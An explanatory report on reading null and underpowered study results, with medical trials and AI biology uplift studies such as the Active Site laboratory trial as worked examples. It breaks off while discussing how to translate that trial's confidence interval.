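# Explaining null and underpowered results to non-specialist decision-makers

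## What a null result is, and what an AI uplift study measures

A null result is a research finding in which the difference between two groups did not reach statistical significance, a conventional cut-off for how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect. Researchers usually report it as "no significant difference", whether the study was precise enough to show that any effect is small or was too small or insensitive to show much at all. That is a problem for people who must act on a result without having run the study, such as a health minister weighing a new treatment, or an official deciding how to handle an AI model after a trial in which its users did not do significantly better than people without it. Medical statisticians have complained about this confusion for decades. It has come up again in experiments on whether AI language models, the systems behind chatbots,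 help people do dangerous things, especially in biology.

### One invented trial

Suppose researchers give forty beginners a laboratory task. Twenty can use only the internet, and the other twenty can also use an AI model. Three people in the internet group succeed (15%), and five succeed in the AI group (25%).

The **risk ratio** is the success rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, here 25 divided by 15, or 1.67. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often a death or a relapse.

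The **P value** is the probability of getting data at least this far from "no effect" if there were no effect. Eight people succeeded across the two groups. If the model made no difference, chance alone would have decided how those eight were split between the groups, and an even four-and-four split would come up about 31% of the time. Every other split is at least as lopsided as the one that occurred, so the P value is the remaining 69%, or 0.69. (This calculation is called Fisher's exact test.) A P value of 0.69 does not mean there is a 69% chance that the model is useless. The calculation assumes there is no effect, so it cannot measure how probable "no effect" is. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts this misreading first in its list of 25.

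By convention, a result is **statistically significant** if its P value is 0.05 or lower. With three successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed ten out of twenty to reach significance. The 0.05 cutoff is arbitrary, and nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of it.

The **confidence interval** is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For this trial, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.46 to 6.1, so the data are compatible with the model roughly halving people's chance of success and with it multiplying that chance about sixfold. The 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true effect if the same method were used in many valid studies. A **credible interval**, the Bayesian counterpart, gives a range that contains the effect with a stated probability, but it also requires an assumption about the likely size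 of effects before the data came in (the prior).

**Statistical power** is the chance that a study reaches significance if an effect of a stated size exists. Suppose the model doubles the success rate, from 15% to 30%. A trial with 20 people in each group would reach significance only about 12% of the time. The other 88% or so of the time, the result would be "no significant difference" despite the real effect. Such a trial is **underpowered**. Raising its power to 80%, a common target, would take roughly 130 people in each group.

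### Two trials with the same verdict

Now suppose a second team runs the same experiment with 2,000 people in each group.

| | Small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, internet only | 3 of 20 (15%) | 300 of 2,000 (15%) |
| Successes, internet and AI | 5 of 20 (25%) | 310 of 2,000 (15.5%) |
| P value | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Difference in success rate (95% interval) | 10 points (−15 to +34) | 0.5 points (−1.7 to +2.7) |
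| Risk ratio (95% interval) | 1.67 (0.46 to 6.1) | 1.03 (0.89 to 1.20) |

The P values match, and both teams would write "no significant difference", but the intervals support different conclusions for a decision-maker. Suppose the official who commissioned the trials had decided beforehand that a rise of less than 5 percentage points would change nothing. Five points is then the **smallest effect that matters**. The large trial's interval ends at 2.7 points, below that threshold, so its result is an **informative null**. The small trial's interval extends to 34 points and includes effects large enough to matter, so its result is an **inconclusive null**.

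The label depends on the decision as well as the data. If the official had set the threshold at 2 points, the large trial would have been inconclusive too. *Dealing with insufficient research evidence* (Oxman, Lavis and colleagues, 2009), a guide for health policymakers, likewise calls a non-significant result inconclusive when its interval crosses the threshold for an important effect. Even an informative null depends on assumptions, such as that participants followed the rules, and Greenland and colleagues warn against treating an effect outside the interval as conclusively refuted.

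The P value cannot do this sorting. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that conventional P value analysis can argue against the hypothesis of no effect but never in favour of it. In the small trial, the data are most compatible with the observed risk ratio of 1.67. A ratio of 1, which would mean no effect, is only one of many values that the data do not rule out.

### Altman and Bland's objection to "negative" trials

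*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a short note in the *British Medical Journal* by the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), is the classic statement of the point. They objected to calling a trial "negative" when it shows no significant difference, because the word implies that the researchers have shown there is no difference, when usually they have only failed to find evidence of one. Iain Chalmers had proposed outlawing the phrase "negative trial" in the same journal ten years earlier.

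The objection matters more if most trials are small, and Altman and Bland argued that they were. They cited a review of 71 trials that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1978 and 1979, all with P values above 0.1. Only 30% were big enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness between the treatments, and a similar sample from 1988 was no better.

Altman and Bland's main example was a trial of treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet, a dangerous complication of liver disease. The trial compared octreotide, a drug given by infusion, with sclerotherapy, in which doctors inject the veins to close them. The reported sample-size calculation called for 1,800 patients, but the trial enrolled 100. Altman and Bland put its chance of a significant result at 5% if the treatments really differed by the amount the investigators considered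 clinically worthwhile. A test with a 0.05 cut-off gives a significant result about that often when two treatments are identical, so the trial could barely distinguish a worthwhile difference from none.

Sung, Yung and colleagues (1993), in *Octreotide infusion or emergency sclerotherapy for variceal haemorrhage*, reported that sclerotherapy initially controlled the bleeding in 90% of patients and octreotide in 84%, with a P value of 0.55. They concluded that the treatments were "equally effective", but their 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0 to 19.5 percentage points. (A lower limit of exactly 0 is hard to reconcile with a P value of 0.55. Recalculating from the percentages, assuming 50 patients per group, gives an interval from roughly 7 points in favour of octreotide to 19 in favour of sclerotherapy.) The data were compatible with equal treatments, but also with sclerotherapy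 stopping the bleeding in nearly one more patient in five.

Inconclusive nulls can also accumulate across studies. Altman and Bland described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five were statistically significant. The pooled results showed a 22% reduction in mortality, but because most of the trials seemed to show no benefit on their own, doctors took a long time to recognize the treatment's value.

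The end of the note is the part most relevant to AI. Altman and Bland accepted that it is usually reasonable to hold off on a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. They doubted that the same default suits possible public hazards, such as pesticide residues in drinking water or the possible transmission of bovine spongiform encephalopathy from cows. They advised people who are told there is "no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there are any data at all, and then to ask for an estimate of the size of the association, not just a P value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of these statistics are still widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training.

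### Uplift studies and red-team studies

**Uplift** is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with existing resources such as the internet. An **uplift study** measures this by experiment, much like the invented trial above. Researchers recruit participants, usually assign them at random to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task, and compare success rates or scores. If the task is to write a plan, experts can score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the result as performance with AI divided by performance without it. When the outcome is success or failure, this is the same as the risk ratio. It has no finite value if nobody in the comparison group succeeds, which can easily happen when the task is hard and the group is small.

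The terminology is unsettled. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used "uplift" for the improvement from one model version to the next, which is different from what an uplift study measures. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

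Red-teaming is a looser practice. Testers play the part of an attacker and try to get harmful help out of a model. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities. A red-team exercise can show that a model will produce dangerous instructions, but not how much those instructions add for someone who already has a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team reports rarely include a comparison that would show this. A **red-team study**, as opposed to an exercise, can supply that comparison. Some teams plan a mock attack with the model, others plan one without it, and experts score the plans. Statistically, this is an uplift study in which the outcome is the plan's score. The research organisation RAND ran an early study of this kind.

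The comparison group has internet access because much hazardous information is already public. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an early study of how language models helped users gather information about pathogens. That study had no internet-only group, so nobody could tell how much the models helped beyond what users could have found online. The difference between an internet group and an internet-plus-AI group isolates what the model adds, which the Frontier Model Forum calls its marginal risk.

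Keeping the internet group from using AI now takes work. The organisers of the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used firewalls to block all known tools based on language models, including the AI summaries on search pages. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a bigger worry in these studies than in drug trials, where patients in the control group probably cannot get the drug.

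### Why the studies tend to be small

Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them, across fields from biology to software engineering. The samples ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The invented trial would need about 260 participants to detect a doubling from 15%. Studies of dangerous tasks seem to be even smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulated nine public evaluations on harmful tasks, and four gave no sample size. Four of the other five compared separate groups, each with 4 to 25 participants or teams.

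Money is part of the reason, though perhaps a smaller part than one would guess. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a first-hand account of the mid-2025 laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. According to the account, the main barrier is finding skilled staff, especially for operations, and most of the costs are fixed. Time is also short, because four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Smaller pilots are easier to arrange but have less statistical power, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges of its own pilot.

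Researchers cannot recruit actual terrorists for these studies, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins, and specialists' time is expensive. They also cannot ethically ask participants to make a weapon, so they substitute safer tasks that resemble the dangerous one. These tasks still require ethics approval and careful oversight. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. Three of the 16 studies in the interviews were never expected to be made public, for security or commercial reasons, and published reports often leave out details of method for safety.

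### Who acts on the results

Developers are the first users of uplift studies. Several large AI companies have written safety frameworks that require stronger protections for a model that crosses a risk threshold, and uplift studies are one way to check whether it has. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, reports that its findings on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse informed decisions about safeguards and deployment. A null result at this stage can lead a developer to release a model with lighter protections, even if the study missed a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field a missed effect is worse than a false alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers released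 new models with additional safeguards after being unable to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

Legislators and regulators are the next group of readers. Paskov and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and that laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations. The officials who read these reports, and the journalists who cover them, will mostly see a sentence or two about each study.

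Funders decide whether to pay for a better study. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large laboratory study that the Forum is funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemic prevention, partly to guide the design of safeguards. An inconclusive null result may give a funder reason to pay for a larger trial, while an informative one may let the funder spend the money on another question.

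## How readers turn "no significant difference" into "no effect"

Anti-inflammatory drugs may raise the risk of atrial fibrillation, the most common heart rhythm disturbance. One team estimated that patients who took the drugs had 1.2 times the risk of patients who did not, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.48. Because the interval included 1, the team wrote that the drugs were "not associated" with the condition, and that this contrasted with an earlier study with a statistically significant result. The earlier study's estimate was also 1.2, with a narrower interval from 1.09 to 1.33.

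In *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019) used this pair of studies to show the consequences of the misreading. The second team had found the same thing as the first, but less precisely. An official who read only the two conclusions would have thought the science was divided. Amrhein and colleagues considered the supposed conflict as absurd as the claim of no association.

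### How often authors make the mistake

Amrhein and colleagues called such errors widespread. A chart from their article, reprinted in *2019's top 100 journal articles* (Boyes, 2019), summarises surveys of hundreds of articles. In around half, the authors wrongly read a non-significant result as "no difference" or "no effect". The University of Oxford gave a similar figure, about 50% of research papers and conference presentations, when it announced a 2026 *PNAS* paper by researchers at Oxford, Manchester and Arkansas. The announcement attributes the figure only to "sources", so it may repeat the older surveys and should not count as a second confirmation.

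The best-documented count of this misreading in medicine comes from *A review of high impact journals* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022). It covered 50 randomised trials published in four leading medical journals between 2017 and 2020. Each trial was designed to show that one treatment was better than another, and each had a non-significant main result. The median trial had 694 participants. Two reviewers independently classified the conclusion of each abstract.

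In 28 of the 50 abstracts (56%), the authors concluded that there was no difference, using phrases such as "no effect" or "did not reduce". In another 19 (38%), they said only that the difference was not significant, which is accurate but tells a reader very little. In two, they favoured one of the treatments anyway, and in the remaining one they acknowledged that the question was still open.

Some of those 28 conclusions may have been right. Hemming and colleagues did not check whether each confidence interval excluded every effect large enough to matter, partly because trialists seldom state how large that is. The 56% is therefore the share of abstracts that concluded "no difference", whether or not the interval supported that conclusion. Only four of the 50 abstracts gave any justification for their conclusion, and only one of those four used the confidence interval.

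Hemming and colleagues examined one case that was clearly a mistake. The ORBITA trial gave 230 patients with chest pain either a procedure to open a narrowed heart artery or a sham version of it. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 30-second gain in how long patients could exercise. They found a gain of 16.6 seconds, with an interval from a loss of 8.9 seconds to a gain of 42. They concluded in the abstract that the procedure did no more for exercise time than a placebo, and the *New York Times* reported the finding as "unbelievable". But the result was an inconclusive null, because the interval included the 30-second gain.

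Psychologists seem to do worse, although the comparison is rough. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles published in ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimated that between 76% and 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding took it to show no effect. Only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it. None of the articles specified a smallest effect of interest, so none could have shown that its null result was informative in the sense used here.

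The rate depends heavily on what the coders count as a mistake. Three earlier surveys of psychology journals found rates of 38%, 63% and 72%. Murphy and colleagues counted softer wording, such as "the groups were similar", as a mistake, though two of those surveys had accepted it as correct. When an article contained several statements about its null results, they coded the one that best revealed what its authors believed, which was often the mistaken one. Both choices raise the rate. The share of articles claiming outright that the effect does not exist in the population, a stricter measure, was still between 54% and 62%. Murphy and colleagues had expected improvement over the years but found no significant change, though the rate may still have changed.

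The misreading also appears in article titles, which many more people see than the results. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* identified 44 titles based on a non-significant result, and 37 of them stated without qualification that there was no effect.

*The significance fallacy in inferential statistics* (Kühberger, Fritz and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of the harm from ecology. Field researchers used to clip frogs' toes in distinctive combinations to identify individual animals later. Some studies found no significant effect on survival, but their samples were too small to show one. Other scientists later reanalysed the evidence and found that each clipped toe lowered the survival rate by 6% to 18%.

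### What a P value does to trained readers

Experiments on how researchers read other people's data suggest that they can mistake "no significant difference" for "no effect", although an author who writes "no effect" may know better and just be writing carelessly.

*Blinding Us to the Obvious?* (McShane and Gal, 2016) reports surveys of experienced researchers, including people who had published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *American Economic Review* and members of the editorial board of *Psychological Science*. One question described a study in which patients lived for an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis in group A and 7.5 months in group B. It then asked which group had lived longer on average, "speaking only of the subjects who took part". The answer is group A, whatever the P value. Yet researchers' answers varied with whether the P value they saw was below or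 above 0.05, and some who saw a P value of 0.27 would not say that group A had lived longer on average.

A natural objection is that this is a trick question, since mentioning a P value shows that the question is about statistical inference. McShane and Gal replied that this was their point, because researchers are so used to looking for significance that they look for it even where it is irrelevant. The objection applies less to their other experiments, in which they asked which of two drugs would be more likely to help a future patient. The data do bear on that question, and the same split at 0.05 appeared. When they asked researchers to choose a drug for themselves, the split became smaller but did not disappear. People apparently reason somewhat better about a null result when they have to act on it than when they have to state a conclusion about it, which may be worth remembering when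 framing a question for a minister.

Undergraduates with no statistical training made these errors less often. The same two researchers reported a year later, in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, that statisticians made them too. More training of the usual kind is therefore unlikely to prevent them.

Kühberger and colleagues ran a different kind of test that comes closer to the position of someone who reads only a summary. They gave short descriptions of two published experiments to 214 psychology students, who had all completed three statistics courses. They told each student that one result was "significant" and the other "non-significant", but provided no data. The students then had to guess the numbers, including the size of the effect and the number of participants.

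The students took "non-significant" as information about the effect and almost never as information about the study. Very few guessed that a non-significant effect was exactly zero (6% for one experiment and 3% for the other), but about 60% guessed that it was very small. Their guesses about sample size hardly depended on whether the result was significant. For one experiment, the median guess was 60 participants if the result was significant and 50 if it was not, and the difference for the other was also modest.

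They were not being foolish. Small effects do produce more non-significant results than large ones, so a null is some reason to lower one's estimate. The students' mistake was to overlook the other common explanation, that the study was too small. (The researchers also discarded the answers of more than a third of the students for each experiment, many because the guesses contradicted the label, so the percentages describe the more careful ones.)

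### Officials and the public

Most of what is known about how officials read research comes from studies that did not specifically test null results. The most relevant is Vivalt and Coville's *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), which recruited 400 people, mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and at the two banks' headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers from government agencies and ministries, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations.

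Vivalt and Coville asked participants to predict how much a programme would raise school enrolment, by assigning probabilities to a range of possible effects. They then showed participants the results of two hypothetical studies, with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none, and asked for a new prediction. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs with evidence, a precise result should change a prediction much more than an imprecise one. Precision affected the participants' predictions less than the rule requires. In a simulation based on their answers, a typical participant who had seen six studies would be too confident, with a range of plausible effects 31% narrower than the evidence justified.

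This finding is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. Vivalt and Coville tested in three ways whether people neglect precision, and only one test was statistically significant. Participants also responded sensibly to the intervals when they divided a budget using real results. Those who saw wide intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to the programme concerned and 5.7 points more to further research.

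In a follow-up, Vivalt and Coville asked 877 online workers how many tokens, out of 100, they would pay to see a study before making a prediction. Some offers described the study's precision as a confidence interval, and others gave the equivalent sample size.

| | Most precise study | Least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| What Bayes' rule would justify | 39.8 tokens | 4.9 tokens |
| Offered when told the 95% interval | 22.4 tokens | 17.4 tokens |
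| Offered when told the sample size | 25.9 tokens | 14.6 tokens |

The best study was worth about eight times as much as the worst, yet people who saw intervals offered only about 30% more for it. Showing sample sizes helped a little. The workers also offered more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval from the same study, although the two contain the same information, presumably because "99%" sounded more certain.

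None of these experiments showed officials the words "not significant." *How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, measured what Brazilian municipal officials would pay to learn research findings, which is evidence of their interest in research but little evidence of how they would interpret a null result. Direct evidence is therefore thin for officials and hardly better for the general public. The closest to lay readers in these studies were the untrained undergraduates in McShane and Gal's work. They did comparatively well, but they saw the actual averages, while newspaper readers usually see only the conclusion.

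An official who gives too little weight to precision will treat a null from 40 people much like a null from 4,000. Vivalt and Coville also found that participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. This habit would make supporters of a school programme slow to accept a null, which is bad news for them. It would also make anyone who hopes that a model is safe to release too quick to accept a null from an uplift study, though nobody tested this in these experiments.

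### Where the misreading comes from

The yes/no verdict is the cause with the strongest evidence. In McShane and Gal's experiments, the averages stayed the same, and readers' answers changed only with the side of the significance threshold on which the P value fell. They argue that readers who have put two results into different categories naturally conclude that the results differ in kind. *Comparing researchers' degree of dichotomous thinking using frequentist versus Bayesian null hypothesis testing* reports a survey of researchers that fits this account. A substantial proportion reported a sharp drop in confidence around certain P values. The drop was much smaller for Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data.

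Journals reinforce the habit. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) cites the *British Journal of Pharmacology*, which told authors to use P < 0.05 throughout a paper to mark significant differences. Hemming and colleagues suspect that editors and reviewers sometimes insist on the phrase "non-significant" against the authors' better judgement. Hemming's group also thinks that almost everyone involved, including patients, wants a definite answer.

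The everyday meaning of "significant" probably contributes too, though none of these studies isolates its effect. In English the word ordinarily means important, so "no significant difference" sounds like "no difference worth mentioning". Kühberger's students, who worked in Austria, did associate significance with medium to large effects, but they might have guessed the same from a yes/no verdict worded differently. Authors add to the confusion, since Hemming and colleagues found that abstracts almost never made clear whether they meant statistical or clinical significance.

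Summaries that drop the interval are a third cause. In the medical review, 48 of the 50 abstracts reported an interval in the results, but the researchers then ignored it in the conclusion, often only a sentence or two later. Press officers and advisers are likely to copy the conclusion, so the interval disappears from their summaries. Requiring researchers to report intervals has evidently not been enough to make them use those intervals when they draw conclusions.

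### Discounting and explaining away null results

People can also undervalue a null result. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) asked 480 economists to assess short descriptions of studies. In one study, researchers gave low-income students $8,000 towards the cost of college. Some economists read that the money raised the degree completion rate by 6.6 percentage points, and others read that it raised the rate by 1.1 points. The other details were identical, including the sample size and the standard error (a measure of the estimate's precision) of 2.9 points.

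When a study had a null result, the economists rated it as less important and lower in quality, by about a third of a standard deviation on each scale. They also thought it was 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, though that might just be an accurate forecast of how journals behave. Journal editors responded much as doctoral students did. Only 3.4% of the economists invited took part, so the exact size of the penalty in the profession is uncertain.

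In a second experiment, Chopra and colleagues asked 95 doctoral students and early-career researchers how precisely each study had estimated its effect. The participants rated the null results as less precise by more than a standard deviation, even though they could see that the standard errors were the same. This makes it harder to defend the economists by saying that a null result makes it reasonable to suspect a badly run study.

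In the college example, a standard error of 2.9 gives the null version a 95% interval from about −4.6 to 6.8 percentage points. That result is inconclusive for anyone who cares about a gain of 5 points, and a reader would be right to call it weak evidence. The error is to mark down only the null version for imprecision, because the significant version has an equally wide interval, from about 0.9 to 12.3. If readers judge precision by whether a result is significant, they will also underrate informative nulls, because even a very large trial will seem imprecise to them when it finds no significant difference.

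Researchers can also explain away an unwelcome null result by blaming the size of the study. In *Heed the data when results are not significant*, Hewitt, Mitchell and Torgerson (2008) looked at recently published trials whose findings had not supported the authors' hypothesis, and described a bias that can run in either direction. Authors who hoped for a benefit may say that the trial lacked power, call the result "borderline", or say that the sample was too small for firm conclusions. If the result points towards harm, authors may instead play it down by stressing that it was not significant.

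Suppose a team hopes that a training course will raise the pass rate by at least 5 points. The trial finds a fall of 3 points, with an interval from −7 to +1. "We lacked the power to detect a benefit" is a poor excuse, because the interval excludes any gain above 1 point. "There was no significant harm" is true but misleading, because most of the interval is below zero. In ORBITA, by contrast, low power would have been a fair explanation, because the gain the researchers were looking for was still inside the interval. Readers therefore have to check the interval to tell whether such a statement is an honest warning or an evasion.

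One cause may explain why readers believe weak nulls too readily and strong ones too reluctantly. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people tend to know which way new information should shift their beliefs but not how far. They therefore make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in laboratory tasks and in betting and financial markets. If this carries over to research findings, readers would overreact to a null from a tiny trial and underreact to one from a huge trial. This is a guess, since none of those settings involved null results.

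### The dispute over retiring significance

Amrhein and colleagues proposed that researchers stop labelling results "significant" or "not significant", a practice that causes much of this misreading, and more than 800 people signed in support. Researchers would still report P values but wouldn't use them to decide whether a result supports or refutes a hypothesis. They would give the exact value, without stars or "P < 0.05", and discuss the upper and lower limits of their intervals.

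In *Abandon Statistical Significance*, McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) propose an even smaller role for the P value. They want researchers to treat it as one piece of evidence alongside earlier findings, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the study and the real-world costs and benefits. They also oppose a proposal by 72 researchers to lower the cut-off for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. They argue that any fixed cut-off sets one balance between false alarms and missed effects, while the right balance depends on the consequences of each mistake. A lower cut-off would also leave more real effects labelled "not significant".

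The main argument for keeping a significance threshold is that it limits overclaiming. If a team measures twenty unrelated outcomes of a treatment that does nothing, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is about 64%. Having to set a stricter threshold in advance, to allow for the twenty attempts, makes it harder for the team to present a lucky result as a discovery. With no threshold, the team can call whatever it finds "suggestive". Hemming and colleagues accept that strict control of significance levels prevents this inflation of false positives, and they think this concern probably explains why the *New England Journal of Medicine* still relies on significance. John Ioannidis, who has long studied unreliable research findings, argued in the medical journal *JAMA* against abandoning significance. Amrhein, Gelman and colleagues (2019) replied with a letter titled *Abandoning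 statistical significance is both sensible and practical*.

RIGHT-2, a stroke trial that Hemming and colleagues praise, shows why defenders of the threshold worry. Patients with a suspected stroke received the drug glyceryl trinitrate before reaching hospital. The odds of a poor outcome were 1.25 times as high with the drug, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.60 and a P value of 0.08. The investigators explained that the interval ran from a trivial benefit to a serious hazard and called for more research, which is far more useful than reporting "no significant difference". But their conclusion also stated that the drug worsened outcomes in patients with bleeding in the brain, before adding that chance might be responsible. An editor who wanted to keep the threshold could fairly say that the first claim went further than the data justified.

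Critics answer that the threshold protects poorly against mistaking noise for an effect. McShane and colleagues point out that researchers can easily get significant results from pure noise if they try enough analyses. When a small, noisy study reaches significance, its estimate also tends to be too large. On this view, most of the protection comes from fixing the analysis in advance, which researchers can do without labelling the result significant or not significant. Hemming and colleagues add that researchers can widen confidence intervals to account for multiple comparisons.

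Officials may feel they need a cutoff because they have to decide yes or no. Amrhein and colleagues say this is the objection they hear most often. They answer that such decisions should rest on the costs, benefits and likelihoods involved. This seems right for a minister, who can weigh a 10% chance of a disaster very differently from a 10% chance of a wasted grant. It is less convincing for a journal editor or a regulator who handles hundreds of claims from people with an interest in the outcome, and may need a rule that nobody can change afterwards.

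The disagreement matters less for explaining a null result than its intensity suggests. A significance threshold limits when researchers may claim to have found an effect, but failing to reach it doesn't justify claiming that there is none. A careful defender of P < 0.05 should therefore object to "no effect" in the ORBITA abstract as firmly as any of the 800 signatories.

Readers can also misinterpret Bayesian results. Hemming and colleagues suggest that Bayesian methods might give readers more interpretable answers, and they cite a trial of blood plasma from recovered COVID-19 patients. The trial found a rate ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.07. A Bayesian reanalysis estimated a 64% probability of any benefit, however small. A hurried reader could easily take that to mean that the plasma probably works.

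## Working out which effects the study rules out

The first step in explaining a null result is to set aside the verdict on statistical significance, find the confidence interval, and state both ends as effects the programme may have. For example, "This programme may lower the pass rate by two points, or it may raise it by ten." If either possibility would change the decision, the study has not settled the question.

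This first reading needs no threshold. Elkins, Pinto and colleagues argue that where no accepted threshold exists, researchers can describe what all the values inside an interval would mean in practice. Readers can then judge which effects are important.

Most medical trials report a confidence interval, as Hemming and Taljaard (2021) note. If the interval is missing, a reader can often calculate a rough 95% interval from the estimate and its standard error, since it extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate.

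A reader can also work out the 95% confidence interval from an estimate and an exact P value. Suppose a press release reports a gain of 4 points with a P value of 0.20. In an ordinary two-sided test, that P value means the estimate lies 1.28 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore 4 divided by 1.28, or 3.1 points, and the interval runs from about −2 to 10. This shortcut works badly when only a handful of people succeed, and it is then better to put the raw counts into a statistical calculator. If a report says only "not significant", the reader has to ask the researchers for numbers.

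### The adenoidectomy trial

Altman and Bland repeated their earlier complaint in a 2004 letter about a trial of adenoidectomy, the removal of the adenoids (tissue at the back of the nose). Surgeons sometimes perform this operation on small children who keep getting middle-ear infections. Granath (2017) describes the trial in *Recurrent Acute Otitis Media*. The 180 young children in it received the operation, a preventive antibiotic or a placebo. Treatment counted as a failure if a child had two infections in two months, three in six months, or fluid in the ear for more than two months. After two years, the three groups had similar failure rates, and the investigators called the operation ineffective.

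Altman and Bland pointed out that the confidence interval included an absolute risk reduction of 18 percentage points. If that were the true effect, surgeons would prevent one failure for every five or six children they operated on. Many parents would accept an operation for a benefit of that size.

Ten years later, Boonacker, Rovers and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoidectomy with or without grommets for children with otitis media*, pooled the individual records of children from ten trials. Among children under two with recurrent infections, treatment failed within a year in 16% of those who had the operation and 27% of those who did not. The difference was 12 percentage points after rounding, with an interval from 6 to 18. A 12-point difference means about one failure prevented for every nine operations.

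This does not prove that the operation helped the children in the first trial. Boonacker and colleagues used a different definition of failure and a shorter follow-up, and their pooled data included the first trial's. They also found the benefit in only some subgroups, and no significant benefit for older children with recurrent infections. But the original interval included a benefit of 12 points, and a doctor who read only the words "not effective" would not have known that.

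### The Active Site trial

The same reading works on the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran this laboratory trial of AI help for beginners in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 with the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so the classifiers cannot explain the result.

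Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Three of the five tasks made up what the researchers called the core sequence: keeping cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Before the trial began, the researchers registered success at all three as their main outcome. Their main analysis included all 153 people, even the 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

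Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The study used a one-sided test, which tested only whether the AI group had done better. The P value of 0.759 is the probability that the AI group would do at least this well if the models made no difference.

The interval means that these models may have cut a beginner's chance of completing the sequence by about three-quarters, or may have multiplied it by 2.6. A large reduction is conceivable because the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. But the interval includes one mostly because there were only nine successes, too few to estimate the effect precisely.

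Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, says that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and the headlines would have been about AI making people slightly better instead of slightly worse. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant difference. With ten, the AI group would have had about twice the internet group's success rate, and the researchers would still have reported "no significant difference".

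### Why the trial excludes a 15-point gain but not a doubling

A ratio means little to someone who does not know the starting rate. The simplest way to translate it is to multiply the internet group's 6.6% success rate by each end of the interval, which gives a success rate with AI of between 1.6% and 17%.

This translation is rough because it treats 6.6% as the exact success rate for people without AI, when that figure comes from only five successes. The researchers also calculated an interval for the absolute difference, which allows for uncertainty in both groups. It runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better.

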